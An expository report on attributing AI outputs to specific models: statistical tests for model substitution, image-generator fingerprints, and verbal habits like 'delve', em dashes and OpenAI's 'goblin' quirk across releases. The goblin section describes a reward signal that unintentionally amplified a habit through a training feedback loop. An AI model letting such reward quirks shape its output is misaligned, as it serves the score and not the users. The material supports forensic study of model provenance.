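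Substitution and distillation are easy to confuse. 林 (2026) explains in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that a distilled model produces its own answers once training is over, whereas a service that substitutes another company's model needs that model for every answer. Researchers who study a model's style using samples from its company's own service have to consider both possibilities. If the model is open-weight, they can rule out substitution by running the published parameters on their own computers.

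Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in how people see them. But its evidence comes from accounts and traffic on its own service, which can in principle show where a request came from much more directly than an answer's style can. According to 林, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request made outside office hours. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing unnamed people, that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) notes that the investigation focuses on user data that may have reached Anthropic, not on Alibaba's larger distillation campaign. The investigation suggests that the regulator takes Anthropic's allegation seriously, but it doesn't confirm the allegation.

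Customers can't see Anthropic's records, but they can test a service statistically. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test that compares the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model it claims to run. For each pair of answers, it measures similarity by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates

discrepancy = average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

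Suppose the only question asks for a random number, and similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "42" 60% of the time, the service answers "42" 90% of the time, and both answer "37" otherwise. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, two from the service with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.58. The discrepancy is 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If the service ran the same model in the same way, the true discrepancy would be 0.

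Samples vary, so the tester needs to know how large a discrepancy could arise by chance. The tester can estimate this by mixing all the answers together, splitting them at random into two groups many times, and calculating the discrepancy for each split. If the actual discrepancy is larger than 95% of the random ones, the service probably isn't running the trusted model unchanged.

The test doesn't need a list of candidate models, so it avoids the main weakness of a closed set. With about ten samples per prompt, it detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published versions. Many services round a model's parameters to save memory, which also changes its answers slightly, so a detectable difference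 doesn't prove that a service secretly substituted another model.

Will Cai and colleagues compared several such tests in 2025 and found that those relying only on the text of the answers had trouble with subtle or occasional substitution. This is because the discrepancy depends on the square of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If a service sends only a tenth of its requests, chosen at random, to the substitute model, that difference shrinks to a tenth and the discrepancy shrinks to a hundredth. In the example above, the discrepancy would fall from 0.18 to 0.0018, and the tester would need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it.

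Selective substitution is even harder to detect. If DeepSeek forwarded requests only from users of particular programming tools, as Anthropic alleges, a customer who sent test questions another way would have seen nothing unusual. Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens give stronger evidence than the text, but many services don't reveal them. They also considered secure hardware that can certify which model a server is running, so customers wouldn't have to rely on style to check.

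## Ears, hands and pixel noise in generated images

Early image generators drew ears and hands badly, so people learned to look there for fakes. Morelli used these details to tell painters apart, but they are less useful for telling generators apart because most generators made much the same mistakes. The best evidence of which generator made a picture is usually in its fine texture, which few people notice.

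### Faults that people could see

The first convincing artificial faces came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other, one to make pictures and the other to tell them from real photographs. The artist Kyle McDonald published a guide to spotting these faces in December 2017 and, according to Inc. Arabia, had to update it a year later because the images had improved so much. McDonald (2018), in *Telling the Difference Between Real and AI-Generated Faces Is Getting Harder*, still listed mismatched earrings, ears at different heights, and eyes that differed in colour or pointed in different directions. The website Which Face Is Real? adds crooked glasses and half a moustache.

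According to McDonald, this happens because GANs have trouble with parts of a picture that are far apart but depend on each other. A network that works mostly on neighbouring pixels can draw two good ears that don't match. Nvidia's StyleGAN2, released in December 2019, made much better faces but didn't eliminate the problem. Scientific American describes an experiment, published in 2022, in which researchers taught people to look for mismatched earrings and blurred teeth in StyleGAN2 faces. Even these people were right only 59% of the time, though the researchers had picked the most realistic faces.

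Extra fingers came with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. By 2022 these models could draw whole scenes, including hands, from a written description. Full Fact's *How to spot AI-generated images* shows party pictures from January 2023 in which people have too many fingers and far too many teeth. Discover explains that training pictures tend to show only parts of hands, so a generator has few complete examples to learn from. Midjourney's version 5, released in March 2023, drew hands much better, but Pope Francis's right hand still looks squashed in a famous fake from that month.

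By June 2024 the obvious faults were smaller. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) pointed to asymmetrical buckles, wispy hair and the merged earpieces of a stethoscope. National Geographic lists misshapen pupils and reflections that fall in different places on the two eyes. The reflections don't match because generators learn what eyes look like without modelling where the light comes from. Reflections improved gradually and at different times in different generators, so it's hard to say when they stopped being a useful clue. Scientific American reports that some newer training courses therefore teach people to notice when a face is too balanced and generic.

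Almost all of these faults are useful only for detecting that an image is AI-generated, not for identifying the model. Six fingers in a picture from January 2023 are strong evidence that an AI made it, but Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 all drew extra fingers, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is close to 1.

One visible fault identified a particular generator. Most pictures by the original StyleGAN, from late 2018, contain a blob that looks like a water droplet. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced it to a step that rescaled each of the network's intermediate images to a standard average and spread, which erased information about their relative strengths. The researchers think the network got around this by producing one very intense spot, which dominated the average and so controlled the scale of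 everything else. The droplets disappeared completely when they removed the step for StyleGAN2, so a droplet points to a design that was current for about a year.

### Patterns left by enlarging a picture

A GAN typically starts with a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in several steps. At each step it fills in new pixels between the old ones and applies the same small filters across the whole grid. If the filters treat new and old pixels slightly differently, they leave a faint pattern that repeats at regular intervals. Many diffusion models do something similar. They work on a compressed version of the picture, which a component called a decoder then enlarges.

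Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, looked for these patterns with a method from camera forensics. Tiny manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave a stable pattern in every photograph it takes. To find a generator's pattern, the researchers used a filter f to estimate the content of each picture X, and subtracted that estimate to get the leftover noise R:

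R = X − f(X).

They then averaged the leftover noise from N pictures by the same generator. The random part tends to cancel out, shrinking in proportion to 1/√N, while the repeated pattern stays. Suppose the pattern has a strength of 1 and the random part a strength of 10. The pattern is invisible in one picture, but averaging 512 pictures reduces the random part to 10/√512, or about 0.44. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues broke such averages down by frequency in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022). All the GANs they tested showed strong peaks, which are what a regularly repeating pattern should produce.

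Marra and colleagues tested 20 networks of three GAN designs, plus two Nikon cameras. They took 1,000 pictures from each source, used 512 to estimate the source's noise pattern, and attributed each remaining picture to the source whose pattern best matched its noise. They attributed 90.3% of these pictures correctly, compared with 4.5% expected from guessing. Most of the mistakes involved two versions of one design that shared a generator. However, many of the networks were trained on pictures of different subjects, such as kitchens or churches, so design was not the only difference between them.

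Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, controlled for this by training four GAN designs on the same photographs. With 100,000 training pictures per source, their classifier distinguished between the four GANs and real photographs with 99.43% accuracy for faces and 98.58% for bedrooms. They also trained ten copies of one design that differed only in the random seed. The classifier still identified the right source for 99.1% of the faces, where guessing would give 9%. Suzuki and colleagues' classifier was right only 46% of the time for three language models that differed only in the seed. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels contains almost 50,000 colour values, so very small differences can add up.

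Visible faults did not explain the result, because accuracy was just as high when Yu and colleagues tested only the tenth of the pictures that looked most like real photographs. JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail, reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 8.8%, no better than guessing. Retraining the classifier on compressed pictures brought it back to 88.0%. Compression had barely reduced accuracy in Marra and colleagues' tests, but they had compressed their pictures only very lightly.

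### Generators of 2025 and 2026

Current generators are still easy to tell apart under good conditions. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared photos of the same 1,000 subjects generated by four leading open models: HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. A standard image classifier trained on 800 of the subjects identified the generator of every picture of the other 200. People who had studied nine samples from each of two generators were right 62.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A hint to compare style, texture and background raised this to 71.6%.

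A classifier given only 38 texture statistics, such as how often particular shades occur side by side, was right 99.8% of the time. The generators also differed in broader features that the requests didn't call for. HiDream tended to produce windows and brick in the background, FLUX.2 warm colours, HunyuanImage sunlight, and Qwen-Image dark and green settings. A classifier given only a written description of the background was right about 71% of the time. When Peng and colleagues shrank every picture to four pixels, a classifier trained on those pictures was still right 84.7% of the time, so fine texture cannot be the whole explanation.

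The last enlarging step can't explain the classifier's accuracy either. The researchers passed all the pictures through the same autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then rebuilds it with a decoder. This should blur any differences between the generators' own decoders, but a retrained classifier still made no mistakes.

The same texture statistics also distinguished four commercial services, including GPT-Image-2.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1. A classifier trained on only 157 pictures from each service identified the right one 98.3% of the time. Some of that accuracy could come from how each service saves its files, particularly since the researchers accessed two of the services through another company's platform.

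*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) reports the best result with many candidates. Its small classifier examines squares of 64 by 64 pixels and combines the results. It identified the correct generator 98.9% of the time among 25 candidates, and 95.0% of the time among 27 in a more varied set that included commercial generators. With only one square, less than half a percent of a typical picture, it was right 91.9% of the time on the first set. On both sets, about 85% of the errors were between closely related generators.

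Livne and colleagues also showed that the classifier relies on fine texture. They took the fine detail from one generator's pictures and added it to real photographs, another generator's pictures and a plain grey field. The stronger the added detail, the more often the classifier named the generator it came from, even on the grey field.

### Compressed pictures and unfamiliar sources

Pictures on the internet have usually been compressed or resized, often several times. Mou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ImageAttributionBench*, tested 13 methods on 31 generators:

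| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, familiar subjects | 90.4% | 97.5% |
| Shrunk, compressed or blurred | 47.3% | 90.0% |
| Unaltered, unfamiliar subjects | 45.6% | 71.3% |
| Altered, unfamiliar subjects | 24.2% | 49.4% |

A different method came first in each row. Omni-DFA held up best against compression and blur, but it was right only 39.8% of the time on unaltered pictures of unfamiliar subjects.

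The test of unfamiliar subjects was hard because the methods trained on a single subject, such as cats, then had to attribute pictures of everything else. Peng and colleagues trained on 800 subjects and still got 98.9% on a new kind of scene, with several people or things interacting. An investigator can probably avoid most of this loss by training on varied pictures. Mou and colleagues also shrank all pictures to 256 by 256 pixels, which may have removed some of the fine texture.

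Training on damaged pictures also helps, because it makes a classifier rely on coarser texture. When Livne and colleagues removed the finer half of the detail from their test pictures, their ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 13.8%. A version trained on compressed, blurred and resized pictures still reached 83.3%, and its accuracy on undamaged pictures was only about one point lower than the ordinary classifier's.

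Another approach uses the generator's own autoencoder, which tends to rebuild that generator's pictures more faithfully than other pictures. Earlier methods measured the total error, but compression and noise can change the total more than the source does. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, instead rebuild the picture twice and compare the changes at each level of detail. If E₁ and E₂ measure the size of the first and second changes at one level, the score for that level is

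z = log E₁ − log E₂.

If compression doubles both values, the score stays the same. The researchers tested seven generators on pictures that had passed through three social platforms. Given one picture by the target generator and one from elsewhere, the method ranked the target's picture higher about 97% of the time if it had samples from the rival generators, and 86% of the time if it had samples from the target alone. The method also needs a copy of the autoencoder, which developers of closed models generally don't publish.

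None of this solves the open-set problem of recognizing when a picture comes from a generator the classifier wasn't trained on. Livne and colleagues trained their classifier on 17 generators and set its "unknown" threshold to accept 95% of the pictures by those 17. Among generators left out of training, it rejected 99% of the pictures by Google's Imagen 4, but only 13% of those by Grok 2 and 3% of those by Midjourney 6 and DALL·E 3. The training set included Midjourney 7, which may explain why the classifier accepted most Midjourney 6 pictures, but there is no similarly obvious explanation for DALL·E 3. When Peng and colleagues left out HiDream during training, their classifier attributed 93% of HiDream's pictures to FLUX.2.

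Edited photographs are even harder to attribute. Much of an edited picture comes from the original, as was true of the rewritten passages in Modarres and colleagues' test. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) compares methods for identifying which of six commercial services edited a picture. Two methods that used only the edited version were right 22% and 37% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 51% when the original was available for comparison.

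### Do a caption's habits survive in the picture?

Many products have a language model write a detailed description, which an image generator then turns into a picture. The picture might show the habits of both models. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each describe 10,000 images at three levels of detail, and a classifier identified the model behind 99.7% of the captions. The researchers then gave the captions to four image generators and trained new classifiers to tell from each picture which model had written its caption. The highest accuracy was 49.85%, on pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

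If the errors are evenly spread, a classifier with 50% accuracy favours Claude over GPT-4o by only 2 to 1 when it names Claude. In a small study, people did no better on the pictures, identifying only 42% correctly, compared with 78% of the captions.

The habits in a model's captions mostly disappear while the image generator is drawing. The generator first uses a text encoder to turn the caption into numbers, and Tao and colleagues could still identify which model wrote a caption from those numbers 94% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the encoder. The pictures left out or changed many of the details that had distinguished the captions. Gemini's captions were the most detailed of the three models' in 84% of cases, but the pictures made from them were not more detailed. A caption that specified a high viewpoint could produce a picture at eye level, and different words for a colour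 often produced nearly the same colour.

The result may not hold for newer systems. FLUX.1-schnell dates from 2024 and is built for speed. A generator that follows its instructions more closely should preserve more of the caption writer's choices. Tao and colleagues suggest using the same test to measure how well a generator follows instructions.

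## How verbal habits come and go between releases

Developers replace their models every few months, and a habit that identifies one version may be gone from the next, just as extra fingers disappeared from generated pictures. Three of the best-known verbal habits of chatbots show how this happens: ChatGPT's references to goblins, the word "delve" and the em dash.

### How goblins got into ChatGPT

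In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI investigated complaints that the model sounded oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed it mentioning goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words usually appeared in metaphors, and the company was not especially alarmed.

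ChatGPT mentioned goblins more often after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and OpenAI traced most of the mentions to one setting. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy answer therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other answer.

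The system prompt explains only part of this. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI had one score meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When it compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, that score tended to favour the ones with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

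1. The score rewards playful answers.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a goblin.
3. Training makes such answers more likely, so goblins appear in more of the model's new answers.
4. Some of those answers go into the examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the answers it is given.
5. The model becomes still more inclined to write "goblin", and the next round starts from a higher rate.

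Even a mild preference grows quickly in such a loop. Suppose 1% of playful answers mention a goblin, and each round doubles the odds of a mention. The rate will be about 2% after one round, 4% after two and 24% after five.

During training, mentions of goblins also increased in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with it. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so a habit rewarded in one setting can easily appear in the other. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

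Nobody outside the company can check these data, but the findings are consistent with each other and the explanation is probably right. However, the company gives only relative increases, so an outsider cannot work out how strongly a single use of "goblin" is evidence for GPT-5.4 over, say, Claude.

Removing the habit took several attempts. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless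 "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

### "Delve" in scientific papers

Most of the evidence on "delve" comes from published papers, which mix the habits of models with those of the people who use them. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) linked published usage to a model's own output. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and write a new abstract from each summary. They looked for words that were much more common in the model's abstracts than in the originals and that had also become much more common in published abstracts by 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" were among the words already attracting attention online.

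*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) measured increases in word use by projecting each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024. The excess ratio is r = p/q, where p is the share of abstracts that contain the word and q is the share expected from the trend. A high ratio doesn't have to involve AI. "Zika" had a ratio of 40.4 in 2017, after an epidemic, but no comparable event explains a sudden rise in the use of "delve".

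In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers on the preprint site arXiv. "Delve" was most common from January to March 2024. In March and April, other researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overused, and from April "delve" and several of the other listed words became rarer.

A fall like this has several possible causes. Suppose a share a of abstracts comes from a model that uses the word at rate m, authors leave a share k of those uses in place, and people writing on their own use it at rate h. Then

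published rate = (1 − a) × h + a × m × k.

Suppose a word appears once per 10,000 abstracts written by people and 50 times per 10,000 written by a model, and the model writes 20% of abstracts. If authors delete none of the model's uses, the published rate is 10.8 per 10,000. The rate falls to 5.8 if authors start deleting half of those uses, or if a new model uses the word half as often, so published counts alone are not enough to tell which change occurred.

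Geng and Trotta think authors changed, rather than the models. The fall began in April 2024, before the May release of GPT-4o, which other researchers had suggested as the cause. Authors had probably not stopped using AI, because use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but attracts less suspicion, kept rising. The timing is good evidence against GPT-4o as the original cause, but weaker evidence against any change in the models, because OpenAI also updated GPT-4 Turbo in April and said its writing would be more direct.

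Other favoured words kept spreading. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found forms of "underscore" in the full text of 0.8% of articles published by MDPI in 2021 and 22.8% in 2025. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that 20 AI-favoured words together rose from 0.240% of the words in arXiv abstracts in 2015 to 0.548% in 2025, with most of the rise after 2022. An investigator who looked only for "delve" would have missed most of these increases.

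### Em dashes by model version

An em dash is the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports a rise of the mark in medical preprints and points out that most keyboards have no key for it. A person has to use a shortcut, a menu or automatic correction to type one, but a model can write it as easily as a comma.

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured the habit directly. Twelve models each wrote essays on up to ten everyday topics, without a system prompt, between February and March 2026. The table adds two later Claude models, for which Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, gives counts by the marketing agency Graphite:

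| Model | Released | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 4.12 | Freeburg |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 10.62 | Freeburg |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1.43 | Freeburg |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 8.29 | Freeburg |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 9.09 | Freeburg |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 2.92 | Franzen |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.015 | Franzen |

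Em dash use grew before it shrank, and OpenAI's models lost the habit earlier than Anthropic's. Two Llama models, from Meta, wrote no em dashes. The figures are rough. In a second run, Freeburg got 0.75 for GPT-5.4, about half the first result. Part of the drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 may come from the change of source, since Graphite had models write web articles instead of essays.

Human writers vary even more. In eight published essays, Freeburg found an average of 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, with individual essays ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. A text with many em dashes could therefore have been written by a person.

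The models' verbal habits appeared in published text after some delay. Pew Research Center analysed 490,000 web pages and found that AI-favoured words roughly doubled between early 2023 and early 2024, from about 12 to 26 per 10,000 words, while em dash use hardly changed. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that em dash use in press releases by members of the US Congress was stable until 2025 and then more than doubled, including within the same offices. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were released that year, so the timing is consistent with model influence, although the study does not identify a cause.

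People still treated em dashes as a sign of AI after OpenAI's models had stopped overusing them. In May 2026, people on social media accused Nike of using AI because a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner contained an em dash (Drucker, 2026, *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*). By then, GPT-5.4 used fewer em dashes than Freeburg's average human writer. The dash was poor evidence that a machine had written the post, although it would still have been reasonable evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.4.

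### New habits in place of the old

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, is the broadest comparison of versions. It compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles on the same topics, 10,000 from each of nine models. All the models got the same prompt, which didn't ask them to sound human or avoid known habits. The study counted a word, a short phrase or a pattern with gaps as a tell if it was common enough overall and at least twice as common in a model's articles as in the human ones. Graphite has a commercial interest in how AI writing looks, but it has published its articles and counts so that others can check them.

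GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did. It also used a group of well-known tells, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often. There is no separate figure for "delve". Novaknown's blog post *How to Tell AI Writing From Human Writing* (2026) reports that the word "all but vanished in 2025". This is consistent with Graphite's result, but the post gives no counts.

Freeburg's figures give some independent support for the fall in em dashes, since GPT-5.4 was already 56% below that study's human average. The 88% figure for Astra comes only from Graphite's count.

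Astra still had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people did, and Claude Opus 5 used the pattern "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often. A phrase can have a very high multiple just because people hardly ever use it, so it may not appear in most of a model's articles.

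The multiples may also differ for other kinds of writing. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, describes a preprint on sentences that deny one thing to assert something grander. It found early signs that models overuse this construction in some genres and underuse it in others.

Differences between versions of a model can be as large as differences between models and people. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, an update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) found that em dashes had almost disappeared, "is genuinely" had become 26 times rarer than in Opus 5, and "can help you" had become eight times as common. But the total number of tells fell only from 2,666 to 2,548.

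### Why the famous habits go first

Developers can remove a habit most easily when they know about it. Em dashes are easy to count, and users complain about them. A developer can lower the score of answers that contain them or remove them from the training examples. Freeburg notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly acknowledged adjusting the frequency of em dashes in ChatGPT. Druck suspects that developers test for particular well-known tells. Few people would notice that a model writes "need not" too often, so developers have little reason to correct it.

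The counts for Claude support this explanation. According to Franzen, the combined strength of 11 well-known features in separating Claude's articles from human ones fell by 53% between Opus 4 and Opus 5.5. The total number of tells fell by 32%. The well-known features seem to have faded faster, though the two measures are not the same.

Removing one habit can also strengthen another. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 100%. If training lowers the probability of a dash at some point from 10% to almost nothing, the probabilities of other tokens, such as a comma, a colon or a full stop, must rise by a total of almost ten percentage points. A model that usually replaces the dash with a full stop will write shorter sentences, and those may become its next recognisable habit.

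Unlike training, an instruction leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It changes the output probabilities in a conversation by adding text to the prompt. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for users who wanted the model to mention them again.

Instructions don't always hide a habit completely. Freeburg told four models not to use em dashes, headings, lists or bold type. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used no em dashes, but GPT-4.1 only dropped from 11.51 per 1,000 words to 3.86, and DeepSeek V3 from 8.66 to 1.57. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", the words became rarer but did not disappear.

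An instruction can also suppress an identifying habit that it doesn't mention. When Freeburg banned headings, lists, bold type and other formatting without mentioning dashes, Opus 4.6 dropped from 9.09 em dashes per 1,000 words to 0.19. Someone looking for Claude's dashes would therefore have missed almost everything it wrote for users who had asked for plain paragraphs.

A model may learn to drop a verbal habit on request before it drops the habit by default. According to TBPN Digest's *Has AI ruined the em dash?* (2025), Altman announced in November 2025 that ChatGPT would finally avoid em dashes if users told it to. Four months later, GPT-5.4 used few of them even without being told. Claude's use of "genuinely" may have followed the same pattern. Willison noted that by April 2026 Anthropic's prompt for the Claude apps included a line against the word. Opus 5 evidently still had the habit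 in Graphite's articles, but Opus 5.5 largely lost it.

### How long a known habit lasts

The three cases give a rough idea of how long a habit survives once people know about it:

- OpenAI first measured the goblins in November 2025, and they were still increasing in GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Druck dates the overuse from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, which makes at least five months and four versions.
- Researchers named "delve" in March and April 2024. If Novaknown is right that it faded from models in 2025, it lasted between about nine and twenty months.
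- The em dash was notorious by November 2025 at the latest. OpenAI's models were below Freeburg's human average within about four months, while Claude was still near Graphite's human rate in Opus 5 and dropped far below it only in September 2026.

A famous habit lasts perhaps six to eighteen months, or roughly two to five releases. This estimate is very weak because it relies on only three habits, two of them closely associated with the same company's models, and their starting dates are uncertain. For instance, people had complained about em dashes well before November 2025. There are also no counts of "delve" by model version. Releases have become more frequent, so the same number of months may span a different number of releases next year.

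Less famous habits can be tracked in larger numbers, but only across one release. Of all the tells that Graphite found in Sol or Astra, 45% appeared in both. If the two lists are about equally long, about 62% of Sol's tells survived in Astra. At that rate, 38% would survive two releases and 24% would survive three. This probably exaggerates how fast habits disappear, because a phrase drops off the list if its frequency falls from 2.1 to 1.9 times the human rate. The estimate is still a reason not to rely on any single phrase.

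### Classifiers trained on last year's texts

A classifier learns many habits at once, so it should lose accuracy more slowly than a list of well-known words. Ko and colleagues measured this loss by training classifiers on one version from each of five model families, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and testing them on three later versions from each, up to GPT-5.6 and Opus 5. They kept the subjects and prompts the same. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

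On newer versions of the models, the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% to 72.0%, while that of Ko and colleagues' own method, which uses token probabilities, fell from 99.7% to 84.3%. If the errors are evenly spread, the first method was originally about 1,000 times as likely to answer "Claude" when Claude wrote the text as when any one other candidate did. On the newer versions, it was only about 10 times as likely.

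Training on more old texts would not have solved the problem. Ko and colleagues' method was right 80.1% of the time with 1,000 training texts per family, while a rival method with 30,000 was right about 73% of the time. Some of the later versions also differ in size, so age may not account for the whole drop in accuracy.

AI detection got barely worse in the same test. Given one text by a person and one by a newer model, every detector trained on the older versions ranked the AI text as more likely to be AI at least 99.8% of the time. The newer versions evidently still shared the features that separate AI text from human text, even though many of the differences between model families had changed.

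Detectors can fail on a new model too. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on scientific abstracts that models had rewritten. Pangram was nearly perfect on older models, but when GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, it flagged only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as fully or partly AI. It did much better after an update in May. Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts in its own test, so the failure may have been specific to this kind of text or prompt.

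New models are not necessarily harder to detect. In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector did better on newer models, probably because its training data contained few texts by the small, old ones. Accuracy seems to depend on how closely the training texts match the test texts.

Human writing also changes, which can make a detector wrongly flag more of it as AI text. To measure this effect without accidentally including AI text, Ren and colleagues trained detectors as if it were 2010 and tested them on abstracts from later years. One detector correctly classified 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating the share of AI text in a collection gave a figure of 15.1% for 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Retraining on current human writing is difficult because developers can no longer assume that a human wrote a new text from the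 internet.

Changes in style between releases make a classifier outdated, but they can also help to date a text. Under the simple Poisson model with Graphite's rates, a 1,000-word article has a 95% chance of containing at least one em dash if Claude Opus 5 wrote it, and a 1.5% chance if Opus 5.5 did. The presence of a dash therefore favours Opus 5 by more than 60 to 1, but the ratio falls to about 8 to 1 if editors add a dash to one article in ten.

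An investigator with a text from 2025 should compare it with outputs from models available that year, collected through the same app or service as the text if possible. Somebody has to save those outputs at the time, because companies withdraw old models and change the system prompts of the ones they keep.

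## Whether larger and more closely related models are harder to tell apart

A new release usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. The developer may have added parameters, revised the model's design, trained it on newer text, or changed the post-training. If a classifier can tell the two releases apart, any of these changes could be the reason, though people often call all of them "scale".

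Most of the evidence on size concerns whether a classifier can tell a small model from a large one. There is far less evidence on whether models from different laboratories become more alike as they all grow, though that question matters more for attribution.

### Sizes and releases within one family

Sun and colleagues tested four finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters (7B, 14B and so on). Their classifier picked the right one 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. For pairs of models, where guessing would be right half the time, the results were:

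| Pair | Size ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7B and 14B | 2.0 | 77.0% |
| 14B and 32B | 2.3 | 63.1% |
| 32B and 72B | 2.3 | 84.8% |
| 7B and 32B | 4.6 | 81.2% |
| 14B and 72B | 5.1 | 85.5% |
| 7B and 72B | 10.3 | 83.4% |

The size ratio doesn't predict these results well. The 32B model is about as far in size from the 14B model as from the 72B model, but one pair was hard to separate and the other fairly easy. The classifier also separated the base and finished versions of Qwen2.5 7B, which are the same size, 96.8% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from the different prompts that base and finished models received.

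Modarres and colleagues tested three sizes of the next generation, Qwen3. Their classifier was right 62.3% of the time for 8B and 14B, 73.8% for 8B and 32B, and 75.0% for 14B and 32B. The 14B and 32B models were the easiest pair to tell apart, although they had been the hardest in Qwen2.5. According to Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3, the 32B model went through a full course of post-training, while the 8B and 14B models learned mainly from the outputs of larger models. The two models that shared a method were the hardest to tell apart, so much of what looks like an effect of size here is probably an effect of post-training.

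Modarres and colleagues also compared four Llama models from Meta, again in pairs:

| Llama models | What differs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 8B and 3.1 70B | Size | 61.4% |
| 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | Size and release | 64.3% |
| 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B | Release | 66.4% |
| 3.3 70B and 4 Maverick | Generation, design and size | 67.6% |
| 3.1 8B and 4 Maverick | Generation, design and size | 71.0% |
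| 3.1 70B and 4 Maverick | Generation, design and size | 72.1% |

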